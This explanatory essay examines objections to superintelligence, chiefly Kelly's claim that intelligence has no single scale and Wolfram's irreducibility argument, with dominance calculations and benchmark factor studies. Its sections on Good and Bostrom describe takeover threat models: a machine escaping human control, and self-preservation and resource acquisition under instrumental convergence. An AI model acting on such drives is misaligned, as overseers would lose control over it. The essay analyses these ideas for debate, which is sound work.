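# Objections that intelligence has no single scale or is bounded by complexity limits

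## What the AI risk argument says about intelligence

Warnings about the danger of artificial intelligence (AI) often concern superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all cognitive tasks of interest. Those who give these warnings fear that such a system would escape human control and act against human interests, perhaps to the point of extinction. Much of the dispute is about timing, or about whether the machine would have any reason to harm us. Two objections instead question the idea of superintelligence. One holds that intelligence has no single scale, so a machine cannot simply have more of it than people do. The other holds that limits on computation prevent any one machine from being best at everything.

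Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine Wired, argued against a single scale of intelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an April 2017 essay that called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. In 2023, Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who founded the software company Wolfram Research, argued from computational irreducibility that no AI can be best at everything. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can, in general, find its outcome faster than by running its steps. Wolfram defended his view in a 2024 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long argued that superintelligent machines could wipe out humanity.

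### Good's intelligence explosion

The AI risk argument goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team in the Second World War. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he did not mean the argument mainly as a warning.

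*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought the argument to a wide public and reprints the key passage from Good. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the later literature on AI risk is about that condition.

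Good defines his machine as one that beats every person at every kind of mental work, but his argument for an intelligence explosion relies only on its skill at designing machines, so it could be bad at poetry. The argument also assumes, as the definition does not, that improvements do not become harder to find faster than the machine becomes better at finding them.

Bostrom tried to make that condition explicit. As Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, explains, Bostrom treats the growth of intelligence as a function of effort ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of further improvement ("recalcitrance"). In its simplest form:

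rate of change of intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Suppose a system does its own research, so that optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance rises faster, growth slows down and there is no explosion. The formula does not determine which case is real.

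The formula represents intelligence as one number, an assumption that bears directly on Kelly's complaint. A defender can weaken the assumption by reading the number as skill at AI research, which is all that Good's inference required. If the number instead stands for general intelligence, the formula assumes the single scale that Kelly denies.

### Bostrom's definition and his line

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, given at the start, is performance greatly beyond the human in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. The word "virtually" allows for exceptions. He had earlier used a stricter definition in his answer to the 2009 Edge question, an annual question that the website Edge puts to scientists and writers. There he described a machine that vastly outperforms the best human brains in "every significant cognitive domain". In the same piece he said that by intelligence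 he meant many abilities, a "panoply of cognitive capacities" that included creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book learning.

Bostrom was also wary of IQ, the number people most often use for intelligence. According to a 2020 summary of the book's sixth chapter on the blog Productivity Readers, he imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455 and points out that it might consist of special-purpose algorithms that excel at intelligence tests but at little else.

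Kelly objects to a different picture of intelligence. He describes it as a literal one-dimensional graph, with a small animal at the low end and a genius at the high end, as though intelligence were loudness in decibels. A reader who accepts this graph can easily imagine the line continuing past the genius. Kelly calls this a ladder, and he thinks it is no more scientific than the old ladder of nature, which had humans on the top rung.

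Brundage notes that Bostrom took the comparison behind the picture from Yudkowsky, who had been drawing such lines in lectures for years. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* shows two of them. The everyday line runs from the village idiot to Einstein and fills the page. His corrected line places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left, then continues to the right. Bostrom showed the same two pictures in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, in which AI starts at zero and takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse.

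Both men used the line to make a point about spacing. If the gap between a dull person and a brilliant one is tiny compared with what lies on either side, a machine that reaches the dull person's level may pass the brilliant one soon afterwards. Readers tend to think the gap is enormous, and so expect a machine to take a long time to cross it. People who accept the line can still dispute the spacing. Yudkowsky recalls that at the 2006 Singularity Summit the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said Einstein should be far off to the right on the diagram.

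Yudkowsky supports his spacing with anatomy. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so they are close neighbours in "the space of brain designs", while a chimpanzee is much further off. This is a reasonable argument about how far apart brain designs are, but it does not establish which minds rank higher. An octopus is further from a human in brain design than a chimpanzee is, but that does not determine which of the two animals belongs higher on the line. Ranking them requires a definition of what the line measures, which the anatomical comparison does not provide.

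### Scales, partial orders and dominance

Three concepts help show how much of this Kelly's objection applies to. A single scale ranks any two minds as higher, lower or equal. A partial order can leave some pairs unranked. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good in every ability and better in at least one.

Choosing a flat shows the difference. Suppose that three flats cost the same and that only size and the journey to work matter.

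| Flat | Size (square metres) | Journey (minutes) | Size minus journey | Size minus twice the journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Remote | 65 | 40 | 25 | −15 |
| Ideal | 70 | 15 | 55 | 40 |

The ideal flat dominates the other two because it is larger than either and closer to work. Neither of the other two dominates the other, since the small flat has the shorter journey and the remote flat has more room. Comparing flats only by dominance therefore gives a partial order. A tenant who wants a full ranking must decide how many square metres a minute is worth. In the table, the remote flat ranks above the small one when a minute is worth one square metre, but below it when a minute is worth two. The ideal flat ranks first in both cases, and would do so at any rate that gives some value to both space and a short journey.

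Even if Kelly is right that minds have no single scale, it therefore doesn't follow that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. The phrase would clearly apply to a machine that was better than every person in every dimension, however people weighed memory against tact. To reject the phrase, Kelly would also have to claim that no such machine will exist. He does predict that AIs will exceed us in many dimensions but that no single entity will do everything we do better.

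Most published definitions of superintelligence require dominance over humans, or something close to it, rather than a position on a single scale. Good's ultraintelligent machine dominates every human by definition. Yudkowsky sets a similar standard in *Superintelligent*, a reference page he edited for the AI Alignment Forum, an online forum for research on AI safety. In every cognitive domain, a superintelligence must either be significantly better than all humans or perform as well as anything could. The second option covers games like noughts and crosses, where perfect play cannot beat a competent human. Bostrom's 2014 definition requires slightly less than dominance because it includes the word "virtually". None of the three definitions requires deciding whether a parrot is cleverer than an octopus. Drawing intelligence as a line does require this if the line is taken literally, so Kelly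 has found a real fault in the drawing.

### Four claims that often travel together

The AI risk argument places intelligence on a line that runs from a mouse to Einstein and beyond, and it ends with a machine taking over. Readers who follow it to that conclusion have usually accepted four separate claims. This section gives each claim a short name to keep them distinct.

The ranking claim is that minds can be placed on one scale. Kelly denies this outright, and most of the rest of his essay depends on that denial. Wolfram's argument is compatible with many particular rankings, but it rules out a mind that surpasses all others at everything.

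The headroom claim is that abilities can extend far above the human level. Bostrom compares human-level AI to a railway stop, "Humanville Station", that the train is likely to rush straight through. *Plenty of room above us*, an essay on the website Intelligence Explosion, gives the usual reason, which is that evolution worked with slow neurons and with skulls that had to fit through a birth canal, so the human level is not a natural stopping point. Bostrom's 2009 piece adds that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one. Kelly doubts the claim and asks what evidence there is that humans are not the limit. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio expressed a more cautious doubt. Brundage quotes him as saying in 2015 that AI research might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, and that human intelligence might face the same wall. Bengio's doubt does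 not depend on Kelly's, because intelligence could have a scale that ends just above the human level.

The argument claims that a machine's intelligence could rise quickly. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes his curve of machine capability. The curve passes the human level and then a "crossover", where further progress is driven mostly by the AI itself. It then passes the capability of all human civilisation and later reaches what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence. She reads its shape as an illustration rather than a forecast. Estimates of the pace differ widely. In 2009 Bostrom described a scenario that takes weeks or hours. The experts whose surveys he reports in the book expected a much slower pace. Taken together, they gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years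 of human-level AI and a 75% chance that it would arrive within thirty. Forethought, a research organisation, argued in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that an explosion driven by better software would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

Kelly rejects the speed claim because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. The economist Robin Hanson rejected it for a reason similar to Kelly's first point. In a passage quoted by Brundage, Hanson says that "intelligence" is only a name for being better at many mental tasks by having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". He therefore saw no plausible way for one project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Here the structure of intelligence does affect the forecast, since a mind made of many parts may have to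 improve part by part. That depends on how AI systems work, which can't be determined from a diagram.

The power claim is that a machine with enough of these abilities could defeat human opposition. Bostrom argues, in Brundage's summary, that a single project might get far enough ahead of the others to achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever those goals were. He uses two other theses to argue that this is dangerous. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine as able as Einstein could in principle have no goal except counting blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different goals have similar reasons to preserve themselves and acquire resources, so a machine could end up in conflict with people without hating them.

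Wolfram disputes the strongest form of the power claim. He rejects the idea of an "apex intelligence", his term for a single self-improved AI that dominates everything else. If irreducibility also limits what anyone can foresee, it limits the machine's plans as well as the forecasts of the people who fear it. Kelly makes no separate argument about a contest between humans and machines, and expects the takeover claim to fail once the claims about scale, headroom and speed are rejected. He comes closest to the subject when he predicts that no one entity will do everything we do better. That would rule out a takeover only if a machine had to be better than us at everything to defeat us.

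## Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" has no meaning

Kelly published *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on 25 April 2017 in Backchannel, an online technology magazine, and on his blog, The Technium. He wrote it to answer the question audiences ask him most often, which is whether computers will become so much smarter than people that they take all our jobs and resources and humans go extinct. He grants that some very clever people, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, think this likely. But he argues that the scenario relies on five assumptions for which there is no evidence, and he offers five "heresies" in their place.

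| Assumption that Kelly attacks | Kelly's heresy |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us, exponentially | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept |
| AI will become a general-purpose intelligence like ours | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the imitation of human thinking in other materials |
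| Intelligence can grow without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are finite |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

The assumption and the heresy in the first row do not quite match. The assumption is about how fast AI is improving, while the heresy is that there is no single quantity whose growth anyone could measure. Kelly discusses speed only under his fourth heading, where he says he asked many AI experts for evidence of exponential gains and they agreed that nobody has a metric for intelligence. His second and fourth heresies also draw on the first. The fifth, about the need for experiments, would hold even if intelligence had a single scale.

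Kelly ends the essay less firmly than its title suggests. He says that he could be wrong and that someone might discover a universal metric for intelligence. He thinks a superhuman AI takeoff is highly unlikely but possible, and calls it a remote existential threat "worthy of considering". He also agrees with those who worry about it that engineers should build friendly AIs with values that match ours. He compares the threat to an asteroid strike, which justifies some spending on precautions but should not govern climate policy or city planning.

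This concession is hard to reconcile with the first heresy. If "smarter than humans" had no meaning, nobody could say that a machine smarter than humans is unlikely, because there would be no event to assign a probability to. Kelly allows that a universal metric might be found, so he treats the number of dimensions of intelligence as an empirical question. On that reading, he claims only that the phrase has no agreed measure, which is weaker and easier to defend.

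### The ladder, the disk and the squirrel

Kelly's argument for the first heresy starts with the ladder of evolution that many people still picture, which rises from fish to reptiles to mammals to primates. Kelly prefers a diagram by David Hillis, a biologist at the University of Texas, who used DNA to arrange species on a disk, with the earliest forms of life at the centre and every species alive today on the rim. Humans share the rim with cockroaches, ferns and bacteria, and all of them descend from some three billion years of unbroken reproduction. Kelly concludes that they are equally evolved, so evolution has no ladder, and that intelligence likewise has none.

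Kelly's conclusion that minds have no ranking does not follow from Hillis's disk, because the disk shows descent, not ability. Blue whales and bacteria are both on the rim, yet whales are bigger. Kelly needs evidence about minds to show that they have no ranking. The disk does remove one bad reason for ranking humans first, which is that they have had more evolution than other animals.

Kelly asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus, a blue whale and a gorilla. If intelligence had one dimension, he argues, scientists should be able to rank them, but there is no scientific evidence of such an order. He considers two other explanations. The first is that animals do not differ in intelligence, to which he replies that zoologists have found many differences in how they think. The second is that they all have the same general intelligence underneath.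 He accepts that this is possible, but says that nobody has a single metric for it, only many metrics for many kinds of cognition.

Kelly's list of eight animals leaves out humans. Even if nobody can rank those animals against each other, they might all rank below us, just as amateur chess players with no clear order among themselves can all lose to a grandmaster. Kelly's next example, the squirrel, addresses this objection. He says a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, though he cites no study for the figure. If he is right, squirrels are much worse than us at other things but better at one kind of memory, so humans are not better than squirrels at everything.

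The squirrel's memory for acorns is a good example of an uneven profile, but if it made "smarter than humans" meaningless, it would make "smarter than a squirrel" meaningless too. Most people would say that a human is smarter than a squirrel, and would still say so after learning about the acorns. They could be talking nonsense, but it seems much more likely that "smarter" in ordinary speech doesn't require being better at everything. If so, a machine could also count as smarter than us while being worse than us at something.

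Kelly then applies the same idea to machines. A pocket calculator is already a genius at arithmetic, and a search engine can memorise billions of web pages, which no person can do. He expects engineers to invent kinds of thinking that exist nowhere in nature, much as they achieved flight with a propeller and a fixed wing when every flying animal flaps. Some hard scientific problems may need one of these new kinds of thinking working together with ours. Kelly thinks "different" is the accurate word for the new minds, though people will want to call them smarter because they solve problems we could not. He calls them "extra-human", meaning outside human experience but not necessarily above it. He expects an explosion in the variety of minds, like the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian period, rather than the explosion in power that others expect.

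Something can be both different and better, however. An aeroplane flies differently from a goose, and it also flies faster. Kelly accepts such comparisons within one dimension, since he says that machines will exceed us in many dimensions. He rejects the step from many such comparisons to an overall verdict.

His last argument against that step is about measurement. Science has no good way to say whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747, and Kelly thinks intelligence is hard to measure for the same reason. He predicts that as machine minds grow more complicated, it will become very difficult to tell which of two is smarter, and people will realise that smartness is not one dimension. But something can be hard to measure and still have a single scale. People could tell hot water from cold long before thermometers existed, and temperature turned out to have a single scale. Intelligence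 may turn out differently, but the lack of an instrument for measuring it in 2017 was not evidence either way.

### Felten's centre fielders

Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a 2017 post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He pointed out that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's heresies were true. A superintelligence "only needs to outperform us"; it need not be like us or be unlimited.

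Felten split the first heresy into two claims, the first being that intelligence has many dimensions. He called this an old debate in human psychology on which he had no informed opinion, and added that the answer for humans might not apply to machines. AI researchers had so far built separate solutions to separate problems, which suggested many dimensions. But he left the question open because a future system might combine those solutions into one capability that beats people at nearly everything.

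Kelly's second claim is that if intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" means nothing. Felten bluntly called this wrong. He gave the example of a centre fielder in baseball, who has to run, throw, tell good pitches from bad ones, and hit both accurately and hard. These are different skills, but every centre fielder in the major leagues is vastly better at the job than Felten because each is far better than him at all of them. He concluded that one mind can likewise be smarter than another, even if intelligence has many dimensions.

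Felten's reply refutes Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. It does not show, and Felten did not claim, that a machine will ever be better than us in the way a professional is better than him. He expected machines to overtake us gradually, in one dimension after another, with a long period in which each side is better at some things. His short-run forecast is close to Kelly's. They disagree about the long run, since Felten thought it almost certain that machine intelligence would eventually surpass ours.

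A commenter on the post found the baseball example helpful but "not entirely satisfying". We know the component skills of a centre fielder and can measure them fairly objectively. The commenter asked whether we understand the components of intelligence as well. If we do not, someone who claims that one mind is superior in every dimension cannot list those dimensions.

This is a fair objection to any theory of what intelligence is made of, but a weaker one to a comparison of results. A baseball club could tell that a player is better than Felten by watching them both play, without knowing which muscles or habits make the difference. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence likewise concerns performance in domains of interest rather than the parts of a mind. The same commenter noted that AI researchers work on problems in the world, which exist whatever kind of mind tackles them. People and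 machines can therefore be compared on the same problems.

A dominance test is only as informative as its list of abilities. Another commenter maintained that there are infinitely many types of intelligence and that machines will always lack some, such as a grasp of emotional motivation. A longer list makes the test harder to pass, and anyone free to keep adding abilities has a good chance of finding one where humans lead.

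### How often one mind dominates another

A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose that only three abilities matter and that each has a score out of ten.

| Mind | Mathematics | Programming | Reading faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Machine A | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Machine B | 9 | 9 | 6 |

Neither the human nor machine A dominates the other, so their ranking depends on a choice of weights, as with the small and remote flats. If reading faces counts *w* times as much as each of the other two abilities, A's total is 18 + 2*w* and the human's is 10 + 5*w*. A ranks higher if *w* is less than 8/3, or about 2.7, and the human ranks higher if *w* is greater. People with different values of *w* can disagree about which is smarter, and no fact about the two minds will settle it, so Kelly's objection applies fully to this pair.

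Machine B dominates the human, so it scores higher whatever weights the abilities are given. This comparison requires only that performance on each ability can be ranked separately, which Kelly grants when he describes each mode of cognition as a continuum.

Even without an overall ranking, Machine A still beats the human in any contest that depends only on the first two abilities. In a race to find a security flaw in software, for example, being good at reading faces may not help, and the human would then lose.

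Pairs like the human and machine B would be very common if minds had many independent abilities. Suppose two minds are scored on *k* abilities, and their scores on each are independent random draws from the same distribution, with no ties. The first mind has a 1/2 chance of beating the second on any one ability, so its chance of winning on all *k* is 1 in 2<sup>*k*</sup>. That is 1 in 8 with three abilities and 1 in 1,024 with ten. The second mind has the same chance of dominating the first, so with ten abilities neither dominates in 511 cases out of 512. If minds were like this, Kelly would be very nearly right in practice, because "smarter than" would have a meaning but would almost never apply.

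The calculation assumes that abilities are independent, so a mind that is good at one is no more likely to be good at another. Suppose instead that each score is the sum of a general part, shared by all of a mind's abilities, and a specific part for that ability alone. If both parts come from distributions of the same shape and width, the correlation between any two abilities is 0.5, and the chance of dominance is 1 in *k* + 1.

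To see why, let *G* be the first mind's lead over the second in the general part, and *S*<sub>1</sub> to *S*<sub>*k*</sub> its leads in the specific parts. The first mind dominates if *G* + *S*<sub>*i*</sub> is positive for every ability, which means that *G* must be larger than every −*S*<sub>*i*</sub>. Since a lead is as likely to be negative as positive, *G* and the *k* values of −*S*<sub>*i*</sub> are *k* + 1 independent draws from one distribution. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability that *G* is the largest is 1/(*k* + 1).

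| Number of abilities | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 2 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 2 |

With ten abilities, a moderate correlation makes dominance about ninety times as likely. With perfect correlation, one of the two minds always dominates, so intelligence has a single scale. How strong Kelly's objection is therefore depends on how strongly real abilities correlate, which has to be measured. The objection would be stronger still if abilities traded off against each other, as his second heresy implies, because a mind that scored high in one would then tend to score low in another.

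Both calculations also assume that the two minds are drawn at random from the same population. An AI is not, because its makers keep working on the abilities where it is weak. If a machine has a 90% chance of beating a given person in each of ten independent abilities, it beats that person in all ten about 35% of the time. If the chance in each is 99%, it does so about 90% of the time. So one side can dominate even when abilities are independent, if it is far enough ahead. Felten's centre fielders are far ahead of him partly because clubs select and train players for those skills.

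### Who agreed with Kelly

A writer at The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, called Kelly's essay "a great essay", although he was not a great fan of Kelly's futurism. He thought it was not really meaningful to ask whether dogs, chimpanzees or crows are more intelligent, because dogs respond to human tone of voice, expression and posture in ways that chimpanzees cannot, while crows use tools and dogs do not. He also worried that people have historically used the belief in one general intelligence to support rankings of human worth, including in the eugenicists' case for forced sterilisation, though he accepted that the two ideas have no logical link.

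In a postscript, the same writer acknowledged that people who are good at some cognitive tasks tend to be good at others, but said he did not think this undermined his argument. It doesn't affect his question about dogs and crows, since a correlation among people need not hold across species. But it matters more than he allowed for comparisons between people, because the strength of the correlation affects how often one person dominates another across tasks.

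The literary scholar Ted Underwood gave a more qualified endorsement, which the blog New Savanna (2022) reproduced. He said that Kelly's essay "mostly persuades me", but that Kelly might slightly understate how far things like parallel processing can simply scale up. Underwood had already remarked that an ordinary laptop has superhuman speed, parallel processing and memory, and that these have not made laptops into evil masterminds. That is a sound warning against treating any one superhuman ability as a danger, though laptops lack many abilities that current AI systems have.

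Philosophers still criticise the idea that intelligence lies on a single line. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, endorse the philosopher Susan Schneider's earlier critique of linear models of AI progress. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that is superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, like machine A in the example above.

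### What Kelly has said since

Kelly still holds that intelligence has many parts, but he has become less sure of it. In *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, a September 2025 post on The Technium, he compared today's theories of intelligence to early, mistaken theories of electricity, including Isaac Newton's. He predicted that everyone's current theory, his own included, will prove "profoundly wrong". He thinks it very probable that intelligence will prove to be a compound of many simpler elements, as water is. With ChatGPT's help, he drew up a table of 49 candidate elements and coloured each according to how well engineers can reproduce it.

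Every's *Transcript* of a 2025 interview traces Kelly's idea to Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who described the mind as a society of simpler agents. The other source was the "mixture of experts" design of some recent AI models, which send each piece of input to a few of many sub-networks. The design is weak evidence for Kelly's view because the sub-networks learn together as parts of one model and need not correspond to different kinds of thinking.

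By 2026 Kelly was freely comparing machines with people. In *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), he divided human-like intelligence into knowledge reasoning, a sense of the physical world, and continuous learning. He wrote that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already greatly exceeded humans in knowledge reasoning but had only some sense of the physical world and seriously lacked continuous learning. He considered this lack a major reason why AI agents had not replaced human workers, who can learn on the job "even if not as smart". In another post, *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, he called the models "superhuman in their grasp of knowledge", whereas in 2017 he had argued that nobody calls Google superhuman for its memory, because there are so many things we do better. He also suspected that making the models bigger would bring diminishing returns.

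These remarks fit the view that intelligence has many dimensions, since each concerns a particular ability or a loose everyday sense of "smart". But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Kelly's three modes also reduce a space of perhaps hundreds of dimensions to a short list of what is missing. He allows that there may be other elements, but if these three are the main ones, a machine that mastered the other two as well as it has mastered the first would be machine B.

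In August 2026 Kelly withdrew the flat assertion on which the first heresy had relied. *Without a theory of intelligence* lists things that nobody knows about intelligence, including how to quantify it and whether it has one dimension or many. Kelly compares this to engineers building steam engines for decades without a theory of heat. He thinks there is a good chance that aligning AI with human values will require a theory of intelligence, and that such a theory might reveal limits on how smart anything can get.

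A month later, Kelly unintentionally gave an example similar to Felten's baseball one. *Robot Basketball*, also on The Technium, describes his bet against the writer Craig Mod, who thinks robots will beat the best human players in a full game by 2040. Kelly argues that it is not that difficult to build a machine that excels at shooting, sprinting or jumping, but that it is hard to combine these skills without trade-offs. He still thinks a specialised machine will inevitably beat every human at basketball someday. Although basketball takes many skills, Kelly accepts that a machine could be better at it than humans, because the score decides who is better.

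In his October 2026 post *Swarm Intelligence*, Kelly returns to the prediction that no single AI will do everything. He imagines a world fifty years from now in which vast numbers of small AIs work together in the background, some only as smart as insects and others mathematical geniuses. He thinks this is more likely than "one huge AI in the sky". But he also says that the swarm would be more powerful than its parts, and that no company or government could control it. In his 2017 essay, he conceded that machines as a class already beat any individual human's physical achievements, but took comfort in the fact that no one machine does. A swarm that can call on its best member for each task would have the abilities of the whole class, so it could dominate humans even if none of its members did.

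## Whether measured abilities line up on one scale

The strength of Kelly's objection depends on how closely abilities correlate. Psychologists have been measuring this in people for more than a century, and researchers now apply the same methods to AI models.

### How a general factor comes out of test scores

Suppose several hundred people each take five tests, say of vocabulary, arithmetic, memory, puzzles and reaction speed. To make the tests comparable, a researcher converts each score into its distance from that test's average, measured in units of the test's typical spread. The researcher then uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the five scores that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible. This sum is the first principal component. If all its weights are positive and it accounts for a large share of the variation, psychologists call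 it a general factor, or *g*.

The share depends on how strongly the tests correlate. With *k* tests, and the same positive correlation *r* between every pair, it is:

share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k*

Five unrelated tests give a share of 20%, which is the share of one test in five. A correlation of 0.5 gives 60%, and one of 0.9 gives 92%.

Human mental abilities are far from independent. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews later findings. The first component of test scores typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation between people, which with ten tests would mean an average correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.6. When psychologists extract general factors from separate sets of tests for seemingly different abilities, those factors correlate above 0.95.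 The general factor also predicts educational attainment, health and performance at work.

The most widely used theory of human abilities, named after Cattell, Horn and Carroll, arranges them in a hierarchy. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes three levels, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Someone who accepts *g* can therefore agree with Kelly that intelligence has many dimensions.

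A general factor also leaves open what causes the correlations. Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistical regularity from *g* as a single mental capacity that explains it. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how the regularity could exist without such a capacity. If a mind has thousands of small, independent processes and each test uses a random batch of them, scores on two tests whose batches overlap by half will correlate at about 0.5. A general factor will then appear although nothing in the mind is general. Another theory, mutualism, holds that abilities help one another develop, as reading might build vocabulary.

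A factor describes differences within the population that took the tests. Among people, good runners may well tend to be good swimmers too. A researcher could extract a factor of general fitness from their running and swimming times, but it would not help decide whether a cheetah is fitter than a dolphin.

### Other animals

This limit matters for Kelly's challenge to rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. There is some evidence of a general factor in animals. Krakauer cites a 2003 study that found one in mice. Krakauer also cites a 2017 review by Burkart and colleagues, *The evolution of general intelligence*, which extended the debate about correlation and cause to many species. Burkart and colleagues considered the evidence from rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but wanted further tests of whether the statistical factor measures it.

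A general factor, *g*, in mice means that a mouse that does well at one task tends to do well at others, but it does not show how mice compare with octopuses. To compare species, researchers would need data in which each species is one data point, from tests that are fair to animals with hands, beaks or eight arms. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that many animals have striking but narrow strengths that suit their way of life, and that skills correlate poorly between species and, to some extent, within them. The mouse study is evidence against their claim about correlations within species but not their claim about correlations between species, so it does not undermine Kelly's scepticism about ranking the eight animals.

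### Factor studies of AI models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of problems) as the tests. An early study by Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts this study with a later one by Ilić and Gignac, in which one general factor dominated. Krakauer's 2026 analysis also found a single dominant factor, as did *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which used a much larger set of models.

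| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | The HELM benchmark suite | 33% of the shared variation for the largest of three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 66% for the general factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% after removing the trend over time |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% for the only factor |

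The studies use different methods, so their percentages are not strictly comparable. The choice of tests also matters. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between Burnell's three factors and Ilić's one partly to test sets that cover too little of what intelligence involves. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that a single factor accounted for nearly all the differences between models on two broad benchmarks, but for much less on more specialised tests of mathematics, multi-step reasoning and following instructions.

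The high shares could be an effect of release dates. Newer models generally do better than older ones on every benchmark, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate if the table covers enough years. Krakauer checked this by subtracting from each score the score he would expect from a model released on that date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between the five benchmarks remained positive. So models that beat the expected score for their release date on one benchmark tend to do so on the others.

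Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as laboratories have started to specialise. On five benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven released in the following six months. He reports a share of 64% for later models on four benchmarks, but this is based on only four models, which he accepts is too few for a statistical test. The decline may be real, but these samples are very small.

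Krakauer also claims that improvement in one ability comes partly at the expense of another, but the negative correlations he cites are not evidence of this. Such a trade-off would help Kelly more, because it would make a machine that was best at everything hard to build. After removing the general factor, Krakauer finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. His method would produce an average close to this even from random noise. The general factor gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weights, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one test requires negative ones elsewhere. Five equally variable quantities that always sum to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. Krakauer has better evidence that the abilities form groups. With the factor removed, competition mathematics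 and advanced science questions still correlate at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53, whereas noise alone would tend to give negative values.

### How the Epoch index produces one number

The best-known attempt to put AI models on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combined 41 benchmarks as of mid-2026. The index has to account for missing scores, since most models have never been tested on most of the benchmarks. Developers stop using old benchmarks when they become too easy, and new ones are too hard for old models.

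Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method that the index uses. If one model has taken tests A and B and another has taken B and C, their results on B connect all three. The researchers assume that each model has one capability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α. The expected score is then:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−α(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

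A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change on either side of that point. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21.

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
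| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes them by setting Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

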